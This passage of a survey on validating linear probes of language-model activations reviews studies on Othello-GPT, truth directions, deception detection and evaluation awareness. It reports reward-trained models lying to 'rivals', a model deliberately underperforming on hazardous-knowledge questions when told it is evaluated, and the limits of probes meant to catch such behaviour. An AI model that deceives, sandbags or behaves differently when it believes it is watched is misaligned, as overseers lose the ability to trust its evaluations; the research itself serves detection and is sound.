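| Othello square: mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | The same | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Coordinates of world places, Llama-2-70B | Groups of 2–4 letters in the name | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
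| Coordinates of New York places, Llama-2-70B | The same | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Age of the user, Llama-2-Chat-13B | Words and groups of letters in the conversation | 0.98 | 0.98 | Headroom too small |

The scores are $R^2$ for coordinates and accuracy for the rest, and Garg computed $U$ before rounding.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and reported that its activations represent the board. Placing a disc in Othello flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between it and another of the player's discs. Garg's floor is a baseline that uses who placed each disc and how long ago, but ignores flips. It classifies 80% of squares correctly, compared with only 74% for a linear probe that labels squares black, white or empty.

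The floor was still ahead when Garg repeated the comparison with linear classifiers throughout, at 0.762 against 0.745 for the probe. This removed any advantage the floor may have had from using a more flexible classifier. Giving a classifier the activations as well as the disc placements lowered its accuracy by 0.001. The linear black-and-white probe is therefore no evidence that the model keeps track of flips.

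The result is very different for an encoding that Nanda and colleagues introduced in 2023, which labels each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). A linear probe gets 99% of squares right, and adding the activations to the placements raises accuracy by 0.18. Both encodings describe the same board, but players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "theirs" on the next. If the activations store "mine" along a fixed direction, a probe for "black" has to combine this with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do because it only computes a weighted sum. Testing only the natural human description of the board with a linear probe would therefore have led one to badly underestimate the model.

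The size of $U$ also depends on the choice of floor. The nonlinear black-and-white probe recovers 72% of the headroom above a floor based only on the square's position and the move number, but 45% above the floor that uses the placements. Garg recommends reporting a series of increasingly rich floors when no single choice is clearly right.

Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of places. Groups of letters in a place's name are enough to predict its location with an $R^2$ of 0.61 worldwide. The published probes close 70% of the gap between that and a perfect score with the 7B model and 77% with the 70B model, so the claim holds up well at this scale. It does not hold up well for New York City, where letter groups alone give 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37) and the probes score 0.22 with the 7B model and 0.36 with the 70B model. Some of the names include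 a borough or a number, so the larger model's better score could mean that it has a map of the city or just that it makes better use of such clues.

In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but a simple text classifier reached 92% to 98%, and every probe's accuracy was within the classifier's margin of error. The classifier did well because GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, which made the attribute visible in the words. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, which suggests that some of the clues were patterns specific to the model that wrote the text. Llama-2-Chat may still represent its user internally,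 but testing that would take conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

A high floor isn't inevitable: wording alone predicts truth little better than chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets.

### Whether the model uses the information

A probe can beat all these baselines and still find a property that plays no part in the model's behaviour. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks on about 70,000 pairs selected so that the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, which meant tense could not help tell the answers apart. They trained other networks on equally many ordinary pairs, and then probed both groups for tense, using new sentences.

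The probes were almost equally accurate on both kinds of network. In one design, they decoded tense with 82.8% accuracy from the network that didn't need it for its task and 82.9% from the ordinary one, and chance accuracy was 50%. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the experiment with singular and plural subjects and objects, in four network designs. Accuracy on the ordinary networks was never more than about 2.6 percentage points higher.

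Much of this information came from the word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. With random word vectors, accuracy for tense dropped to just over 60%, but it stayed above chance and again hardly depended on whether tense varied in the training data.

In an artificial task, networks had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random later place in half of the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. The probe was less accurate on networks with smaller activation vectors, so networks may keep irrelevant information partly because they have room for it.

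Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one. That seems right if the probe could have found the information in any form, but the Othello results show that a negative result from a linear probe can be misleading.

Testing directly whether a model uses a property requires changing its activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured the effect on its word predictions. If a property matters for the predictions, removing it should make them worse. They found that a probe's accuracy in decoding a property was not correlated with the property's importance for the task. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which concepts a model relies on.

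Removal has difficulties of its own. The simplest way to remove a direction $v$ from an activation $h$ is to subtract the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{v \cdot v}\,v.$$

Take the earlier invented example, where truth adds (2, 0) to an activation and formal wording adds (3, 2). Logistic regression found the direction (2, −3), which separated true from false perfectly. Subtracting it moves all four statements onto a single line:

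| Statement | Original activation | Position along the line after removing (2, −3) | Activation after removing (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, casual | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| True, casual | (2, 0) | 0.46 | (0, 0) |
| False, formal | (3, 2) | 1 | (0, 2) |
| True, formal | (5, 2) | 1.46 | (0, 2) |

After the direction is removed, the probe that found it no longer works, but the activations still contain information about truth. Each true statement lies slightly further along the line than the false one with the same wording, and a new probe would reach an AUROC of 0.75. If the model's output didn't change after the removal, the researcher could not conclude that the model doesn't use that information.

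Removing the difference of means, (2, 0), erases truth completely, since true and false statements with the same wording become identical. But it also shrinks the effect of formal wording from (3, 2) to (0, 2). If the output then changes, the cause could be the loss of truth or the damage to formality. Ravichander and colleagues likewise point out that if a model still performs its task after a property is removed, it did not need that property, but worse performance does not show that the model needed it.

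## Training labels that fit more than one concept

A probe can beat both a random network and a text classifier and still be named after the wrong concept. Training fits the probe's weights to a list of zeros and ones, and the result is the same whether the researcher calls that list "truth" or something else. If two concepts give every training example the same label, a probe for one is also a probe for the other. This is called aliasing, a form of non-identifiability that more data cannot fix.

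### A game with allies and rivals

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies aliasing with a game in which two concepts agree on some trials and disagree on others. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user then claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. A model that plays well tells allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The model replies with a single letter, and the code changes from trial to trial (for example, L for 0 and K for 1), so no letter always stands for the same answer.

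Each trial has a true bit and a prescribed answer, which is the answer the game calls for.

| Trial | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally, flag is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally, flag is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival, flag is 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival, flag is 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher who wants to catch a deceptive model has many examples of honest answers and none of deceptive ones, and so trains a truth probe on ally trials only. The true bit and the prescribed answer are identical on ally trials, so the researcher has also trained a prescribed-answer probe. Testing the probe on new ally trials cannot show which of the two it detects.

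If the probe then gets an AUROC near 0 on rival trials, it may be detecting the prescribed answer, which is always the opposite of the truth on those trials. The score alone therefore doesn't show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

Let $s$ be the probe's score, $X_1$ a random rival trial whose true bit is 1, and $X_0$ a random rival trial whose true bit is 0. Counting ties as half, the probe's AUROC as a truth detector is

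$$A_{\text{truth}} = P\big(s(X_1) > s(X_0)\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(s(X_1) = s(X_0)\big).$$

The prescribed answer is 1 on exactly those rival trials where the true bit is 0. Scoring the same probe as a detector of the prescribed answer therefore just swaps the two kinds of trial:

$$A_{\text{prescribed}} = P\big(s(X_0) > s(X_1)\big) + \tfrac12 P\big(s(X_1) = s(X_0)\big).$$

For any pair of trials, either the first score is higher, the second is higher, or they are equal. The probabilities of these outcomes add up to 1, so

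$$A_{\text{truth}} + A_{\text{prescribed}} = 1.$$

For example, suppose two rival trials with a true bit of 1 have scores of 1 and 3, and two with a true bit of 0 have scores of 2 and 4. Of the four pairs that compare a 1 trial with a 0 trial, only one (3 against 2) gives the 1 trial the higher score. The AUROC is therefore 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu computed both values for 751 combinations of experiment and layer, and the sum never differed from 1 by more than a rounding error. This only checks the code, because the relation follows from the labels and would hold for any model. The relation also doesn't determine which concept a particular probe will follow on rival trials, which depends on the model and has to be found by experiment.

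### Adding rival trials to the training data

In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The trained model gave a false answer on every rival trial. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth over three training runs. Probes trained on ally and rival trials together, using the same activations, scored 1.000 in all three runs, so the model still represented the true bit.

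| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC for truth, trained on allies | AUROC for truth, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, told to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one fixed answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
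| Mistral-7B, one fixed answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The models in the last two rows failed to learn the game and gave every rival the same answer, which was false about half the time. Their ally-trained probes mostly ranked the truth correctly on rival trials. The two Llama models started from the same weights and differed only in training settings, yet one model's probe scored 0.056 and the other's 0.815. The score also depends on the layer, since in several models with a low final-layer score, an ally-trained probe at an earlier layer ranked the truth perfectly.

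The training labels for the probe trained on both kinds of trial match the prescribed answer for allies and the opposite answer for rivals. No weighted sum of prescribed answer and role can produce this pattern. Reversing the sign of the ally-trained probe would not reproduce it either, because the reversed probe would fit rival trials but get ally trials wrong. In four reward-trained models, the directions of the ally-trained probe and the probe trained on both kinds of trial had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 to 0.59, where 1 would mean identical directions and −1 opposite ones.

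The most important limitation, as Jayabahu acknowledges, is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may simply detect a copy of the input. To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts in which the model had to work out the bit, for instance by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model told to deceive rivals, the probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated bit was decodable by layer 4. The delay suggests that this probe detects something the model computed. However, no model in these experiments learned to deceive rivals reliably about an inferred bit, so the case most relevant to a deception monitor remains untested.

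The comparison of training sets is also imperfectly controlled, because training on both kinds of trial used about 700 examples instead of 350, so some of the improvement could come from having more data. Training on both kinds also requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer who has never caught the model deceiving will not have. Information that a probe can decode may not affect the model's output. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the better truth direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

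### Refitting the probe or keeping it frozen

Aliasing also complicates comparisons between models, prompts or stages of training. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 15 system prompts about how to treat rivals, ranging from a hint to a strict order to lie. For each of 14 prompts, Jayabahu trained a new probe on the ally trials, and the probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. This spread could easily be misread as evidence that some prompts made the model suppress the truth.

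Jayabahu then trained one probe with the remaining prompt and applied it, unchanged, to the other 14. The AUROCs ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. The largest disagreement was on a prompt where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, and both used the same activations on the same rival trials, so the difference came entirely from the probes. Another prompt with almost the same rate of deception (80.3% against 80.5%) had a refitted AUROC of 0.998, so the model's behaviour didn't explain the low score.

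A frozen probe can also mislead. When Jayabahu applied a direction from trials with a stated bit to trials with an inferred one, the AUROC fell to 0.282 in one model, although refitted probes reached 1.000. A frozen probe fails if the concept lies along a different direction in the new setting, but refitting can produce a probe that detects a different concept. Jayabahu recommends reporting both results, which at least shows when they disagree.

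### When two labels agree most of the time

Few real datasets alias two concepts perfectly, but a partial overlap can be enough to mislead. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof. Let $T$ be the expected concept and $N$ a confound, both 0 or 1, and suppose the probe computes

$$s = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

Every example with the concept scores at least 1, and every example without it scores at most $\alpha$, which is less than 1. The AUROC is therefore 1, even though the score changes whenever the confound does. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the four combinations of concept and confound score 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

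Klein tested how much this matters by training probes to detect whether a restaurant review was positive about the service. In the training data, opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on pairs of reviews in which a person had rewritten only the opinion of the food. For the Qwen2.5-7B probes whose AUROCs were statistically equivalent to the best one's, this rewriting moved service scores by 54% to 83% of the average gap between positive and negative service reviews. Probes for whether a biography described a surgeon or a nurse had almost perfect AUROCs, but changing only the person's gender moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the corresponding gap. Probes with higher AUROCs weren't reliably less affected by these changes.

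The overlap in the training data caused most of this effect. People use "I" and "my" about equally often in positive and negative Amazon reviews, so first-person wording normally doesn't predict sentiment. When Klein selected training reviews in which it predicted sentiment 90% of the time, changing the wording moved the sentiment scores of the best probes by 11% to 25% of the gap in Qwen. When it predicted sentiment 70% of the time, the scores moved by only 2% to 8%. With no correlation in training, the systematic effect mostly disappeared, though food opinions still moved some service scores by up to 28%. Klein links this remaining effect to the activation directions for food and service, which are far from perpendicular.

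For two balanced labels, 90% agreement means a correlation of 0.8, and 70% agreement means 0.4. The results therefore fit well with *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), which found that probes identified known concepts about equally well up to a correlation of 0.5 and less well at higher correlations.

A researcher who can name the confound in advance and label it can choose a better probe without rewritten texts. Klein ranked probes by their AUROC on only the examples where concept and confound disagree, such as good service with bad food. In Qwen, choosing the top probe this way instead of by ordinary AUROC reduced the effect of food opinions from 69% to 54% of the gap, and the effect of gender from 22% to 13%. Adding probes with the confound's direction removed to the candidates reduced these effects to 34% and 3%, and lowered AUROC by less than 0.01.

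### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It worries safety researchers because a model that behaves better during tests would make the results unreliable. Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests that it is, so several groups have looked for the concept in the activations instead.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) probed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for evaluation awareness. For their preferred probe, they paired each of 203 questions, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", with the answer yes and with the answer no. They then took the difference between the average activations for the two answers. They measured how well this direction separated test prompts from real-use prompts in the Situational Awareness Dataset, using the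 labels assigned by the dataset's creators.

| Score used to separate the prompts | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.816 |
| Random direction | 0.517 |
| Prompt length | 0.584 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness and was not exploiting spurious correlations. They then applied it to datasets that researchers use to test models for deception. The probe classified 94.2% of the prompts in one dataset and 100% in another as tests, which they took as a sign that such tests look artificial to the model.

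Nguyen and colleagues' controls are useful, but each covers only one simple alternative. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on the same kind of prompts, using only which words occurred in each. It reached an AUROC of 0.993, while length alone gave 0.595, close to Nguyen and colleagues' figure. The prompts labelled as tests are multiple-choice questions and the others are requests from real users, so words like "choices" and "write" are almost enough to tell the two apart. A direction that responds to multiple-choice format could therefore score well even if it had nothing to do with being tested.

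The classifier was trained on the labels it had to predict, so its higher score doesn't prove that the probe relied on format. Both prompts in each of the probe's training pairs were multiple-choice questions, which is some evidence that it didn't. Still, the model may well represent talk of evaluations and the format of an exam question similarly. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure, and that the probe mistook some users' maths questions for tests because they resembled benchmark problems.

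The random direction was also a weaker control than it seems. Nguyen and colleagues chose the probe's layer from 80 candidates based on its performance on the same dataset, but they tested the random direction only at that layer. A fairer comparison would also test the random direction at every layer and use its best result.

### Crossing context with format

The way to separate a test from the look of a test is to include tests that don't look like tests, and ordinary requests that do. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built such a crossed design for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It has four groups of prompts:

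- tests in benchmark format, from standard sets of exam and maths questions;
- tests in casual format, for which Devbunova used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark;
- ordinary requests in casual format, from real conversations with ChatGPT;
- ordinary requests in benchmark format, which another language model produced by rewriting real requests as multiple-choice questions or maths problems.

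Devbunova trained one set of probes on only the first and third groups, where context and format always go together, and a second set on all four groups. Devbunova also matched the prompt lengths in the first and third groups.

| Share classified as a test (layer 24) | Trained on two groups | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
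| Ordinary request, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary request, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe trained on two groups misclassified almost all examples in both new groups, as a format detector would. Results at the other reported layers were nearly the same. Rewriting the ordinary requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template, not the style. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites had mistakenly included an answer. Removing these answers raised the error rate for multiple-choice rewrites from 55–70% to about 94%.

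This shows what happens to a probe when format and context vary together in its training data. It doesn't show that Nguyen and colleagues' probe has the same fault, because they built theirs from yes and no answers instead of benchmark and chat prompts.

Devbunova interprets the success of the probe trained on all four groups as learning the underlying concept, but the probe could have done just as well by recognising the typical content of one source. All the ordinary requests, rewritten or not, came from a single collection of ChatGPT conversations, and all the tests came from other sources, so the crossed design separates the concept from format but not from source. The probe also classified none of the 920 prompts it was given from two safety benchmarks as tests, though they were tests as much as the others were. Holding out a whole source would have been a stronger check than holding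 out 20% of the prompts from each.

### How the wording changes the result

Someone still has to write matched contrast prompts. Noël wrote six introductions that told the model it was in a test and six that told it it was in real use, and combined them into 36 pairs. The same task followed every introduction. For each pair, Noël computed the difference of mean activations and scored it on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. The score, which is the one used in this area of research, was the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer.

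The results below are for four sizes of Qwen2.5, given in billions of parameters. All three rows use the same test introduction, about an oversight team watching the session. Only the introduction for real use differs.

| Introduction for real use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |
| A request to a live application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
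| An agent halfway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |

Someone who happened to write the first introduction would report that evaluation awareness declines as models grow, while the third would lead them to report that it increases. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trends were not just noise. When Noël computed each pair's trend separately on two halves of the 400 prompts, the results agreed closely, with an estimated reliability of 0.874 for the full set of prompts. Two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also gave correlations of both signs.

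The directions also depended on the wording. Two directions computed from the same pair of introductions but with different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37, or about 68° apart. If all the introductions isolated one concept, the similarity between directions from different pairs should have been much closer to 0.9995.

Noël then divided the variation in the scores among its sources. Stable differences between the models accounted for 0.8%. Much more came from the interaction between model and wording, meaning that different introductions ranked the models differently. The reliability of a comparison between models, using $k$ wordings and $n$ sets of test prompts, is

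$$R = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{wording}}}{k} + \dfrac{V_{\text{prompts}}}{n} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{kn}},$$

where $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance due to the model, $V_{\text{wording}}$ and $V_{\text{prompts}}$ are the variances due to its interactions with the wording and the test prompts, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is what remains. A value of 1 would mean that the scores differ only because the models do. With one wording and one set of prompts, the usual practice, it was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, because they do nothing to the term for wording. Unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541, still below the conventional target of 0.80. About nine wordings would reach the target if the models really differed as much as published scores suggest.

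These exact values come from four models of one family and from introductions that one researcher wrote, so they may not carry over. In the other two families, the reliability of the usual practice was at most 0.263, also far below 0.80. The evidence that one wording isn't enough is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular number of wordings. The choice of contrast prompts also matters in activation patching.

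Chaudhary and colleagues had earlier found that evaluation awareness increases with model size, while Manek had found that it decreases. Both correlations lie within the range that Noël obtained by changing the wording. Allowing for the advantage of picking the best layer lowered Chaudhary and colleagues' correlation only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël could not test how much this correlation depends on their wording, because that would have required running 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

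For Manek's data, Noël also built the fairer random control. It keeps the contrast prompts and the search over layers but randomly reverses the difference within each pair, so the resulting direction has no consistent meaning. These directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. A meaningless direction can score about 0.2 on this scale, so a score of that size is not clear evidence of a signal.

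### Whether models represent being tested

None of this shows that models lack the concept. A model could represent being tested even if a badly designed probe detects multiple-choice questions instead. Devbunova and Noël both say they are criticizing the probes.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, offer some evidence that it does. They took 16 pairs of contrast prompts from Hua and colleagues, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and computed directions for six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At the best layer, each model's direction separated honesty-benchmark prompts from real user prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that these two groups also differ in topic, style and length, but argue that surface features are unlikely to explain the result because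 the 16 training pairs match in those respects. However, matching the training pairs doesn't remove the differences between the test groups, and Noël's directions depended on the wording even though the tasks were identical.

Their steering experiment is better evidence. Shifting a model's activations along the direction, towards evaluation, made the model more likely to mention being tested. Another language model rated such mentions from 0 to 3, and the average rating rose by about 0.2 to 1.5 points in three models. So the direction has some influence on what these models write about tests. It is harder to tell whether the direction represents a belief about the current situation, because a direction that only made words about evaluation more likely could have a similar effect. Without steering, the probe's score for a prompt was hardly related to whether the model mentioned a test, but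 this comparison was unlikely to find a relation because at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no such mention.

Steering affected behaviour much less in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. They told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that it was being evaluated and should therefore do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy dropped from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence to the prompt saying that this was real use recovered 83%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that when the model underperforms on purpose, it doesn't use the representation their probe found.

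A better test of these probes would label each prompt by whether the model recognised an evaluation, instead of by where the prompt came from. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, created such a label by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a special symbol in its answer when it recognised an evaluation. They tried to predict the symbol with ten probes built on the original model. Four used contrast prompts, and their median AUROCs over four benchmarks were between 0.45 and 0.56, about what guessing would give. The best of the other six, which used the model's written reasoning as training data, reached 0.661.

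One direction from Hua and colleagues' contrast prompts scored 0.931 on one benchmark and between 0.44 and 0.50 on the other three. In the benchmark where it scored 0.931, every prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

These low scores are evidence that the probes are poor detectors, but they are weaker evidence about the concept. Donnelly and colleagues found that the symbol mostly follows signs of an exam question and largely misses cases where the original model would have recognised a test from the purpose of the request. A probe that detected recognition based on purpose would therefore score badly against this label. The extra training may also have changed the activations enough to make probes from the original model less accurate.

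## Directions said to represent truth

Truth is a convenient concept to look for because statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" are easy to label as true or false, whereas it is difficult to label prompts by whether a model recognised a test. Several groups have reported a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. Other researchers have argued that these directions represent something else, such as how closely two words are associated or what a character in the text believes.

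### Searching without labels

People can only label statements they can check, and they sometimes make mistakes, so a probe trained on their labels may detect what people believe rather than what is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

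For each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", CCS takes the activations for two texts, one answering yes and the other no. It subtracts the average activation of all the yes texts from each yes text, and does the same for the no texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "yes". A linear probe then turns the two activations into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that the yes text and the no text are true. Training minimises

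$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(p_i^+ - (1-p_i^-)\big)^2 + \min(p_i^+,\,p_i^-)^2\Big].$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't sum to 1. That term is 0 for a probe that always outputs 0.5, so the second term pushes one of the two probabilities towards 0. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The probe's answer to a question is yes if the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$ is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", and for simplicity Burns and colleagues chose whichever gave the higher accuracy.

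Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after adjusting for their bias towards one answer, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to push the models towards wrong answers. In a model called UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This would be expected if CCS detects information in the model about which answer is true, rather than which answer the model is about to write. However, this evidence comes from a single model, because the wrong answers had little effect on most of the others.

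### Why consistency doesn't single out truth

The argument for CCS assumes that few features besides truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-no property of a question is. The proof is short:

1. Pick any property $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters.
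2. Consider a probe that outputs $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$.
3. If $h = 1$, the outputs are 1 and 0. The first term of the loss is $(1-(1-0))^2 = 0$ and the second is $\min(1,0)^2 = 0$.
4. If $h = 0$, the outputs are 0 and 1. The terms are $(0-(1-1))^2 = 0$ and $\min(0,1)^2 = 0$.
5. The total loss is 0, the lowest possible, and the probe's answer to each question is simply $h$.

Such a probe gives a high score to a text containing a question and its answer if the question has an even number of letters and the answer is yes, or if the number is odd and the answer is no. Changing the answer from yes to no always reverses the score, just as it reverses the answer's truth value.

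A second theorem covers probes whose outputs aren't exactly 0 or 1. Any probe can be changed to predict any chosen property by replacing both outputs with 1 minus their value on each question where the probe's answer differs from the property. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Both pairs miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, so the first term of the loss stays the same. The second term changes only because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this imbalance, and under the corrected loss the new probe has exactly the same loss as the original.

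The theorems show that these rival probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to compute most of them from real activations, and training may still favour truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, and on two smaller models. They used CCS and two standard unsupervised methods: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts the data into clusters.

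In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested the methods on telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. All three methods had done well on the ordinary prompts, but the extra words reduced their accuracy on sentiment to about 50%. PCA and k-means separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting weights. Logistic regression trained with labels still classified sentiment well, so the activations still contained information about it.

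Real datasets rarely contain anything like the random words, so another experiment inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. The text that follows says "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", and Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether "positive" or "negative" there matches the word in Alice's opinion. This explanation is simpler than concluding that the methods found a representation of her beliefs.

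In a subtler version, Alice sorted texts by topic and deliberately gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The final question in the prompt did not state her answer. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answers she would have given about companies but did well on other topics. PCA and k-means still mostly predicted the right answers.

These failures were less common in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions. Alice's opinion had to appear several times before the methods reliably predicted it. But other results also suggest that the consistency loss contributes little to CCS's performance. Emmons had noticed that PCA on the differences between paired activations did 97–98% as well as CCS in Burns and colleagues' experiments. Farquhar and colleagues found that the predictions of the two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone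 would explain. The 71.2% accuracy is therefore evidence that truth, or something correlated with it, was often a prominent feature of those datasets. It is weaker evidence that CCS can identify truth.

Another approach, which Burns suggested, is to find all the features that behave like truth and then work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Burns assumed there would be only a few such features. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that assumption, because predicting internet text requires a model to represent what many different people and groups believe.

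### Adding the word "not"

Labels let researchers specify truth directly, but they don't rule out aliasing. Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to classify statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects as true or false, and these probes also worked on subjects left out of training. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30B and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun."

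| Accuracy on | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts, no negations in training | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts, negated company statements in training | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Statements about companies | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated company statements, no negations in training | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
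| Negated company statements, negated facts in training | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

About half of the negated statements are true, so a probe that had found nothing useful in them would score about 50%, well above the 37% observed. These probes seem to have found a property that correlates with truth in ordinary sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. That property could be how closely the words are associated, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together whether or not the sentence contains "not".

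Adding negated statements about one subject to the training data raised accuracy on the other subject only slightly above chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably not found a representation of truth. However, the training data made the test hard. The probes tested on negated facts were trained on only 550 negated statements and roughly 16,000 ordinary ones. These included the ordinary version of each test statement, with the opposite label, so a probe that had memorised a fact would get its negation wrong. The experiment shows that these probes don't detect truth in general, but LLaMA may still represent it.

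### The case for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark responded with simpler statements and linear probes. They wrote datasets in pairs, so that a feature such as close association would correlate with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. One pair consists of true and false statements about where cities are, with "not" in one dataset and without it in the other. Another pair has statements that one number is larger than another in one dataset, and statements that one number is smaller than another in the other. Training on both datasets in a pair should weaken the influence of such features on the probe.

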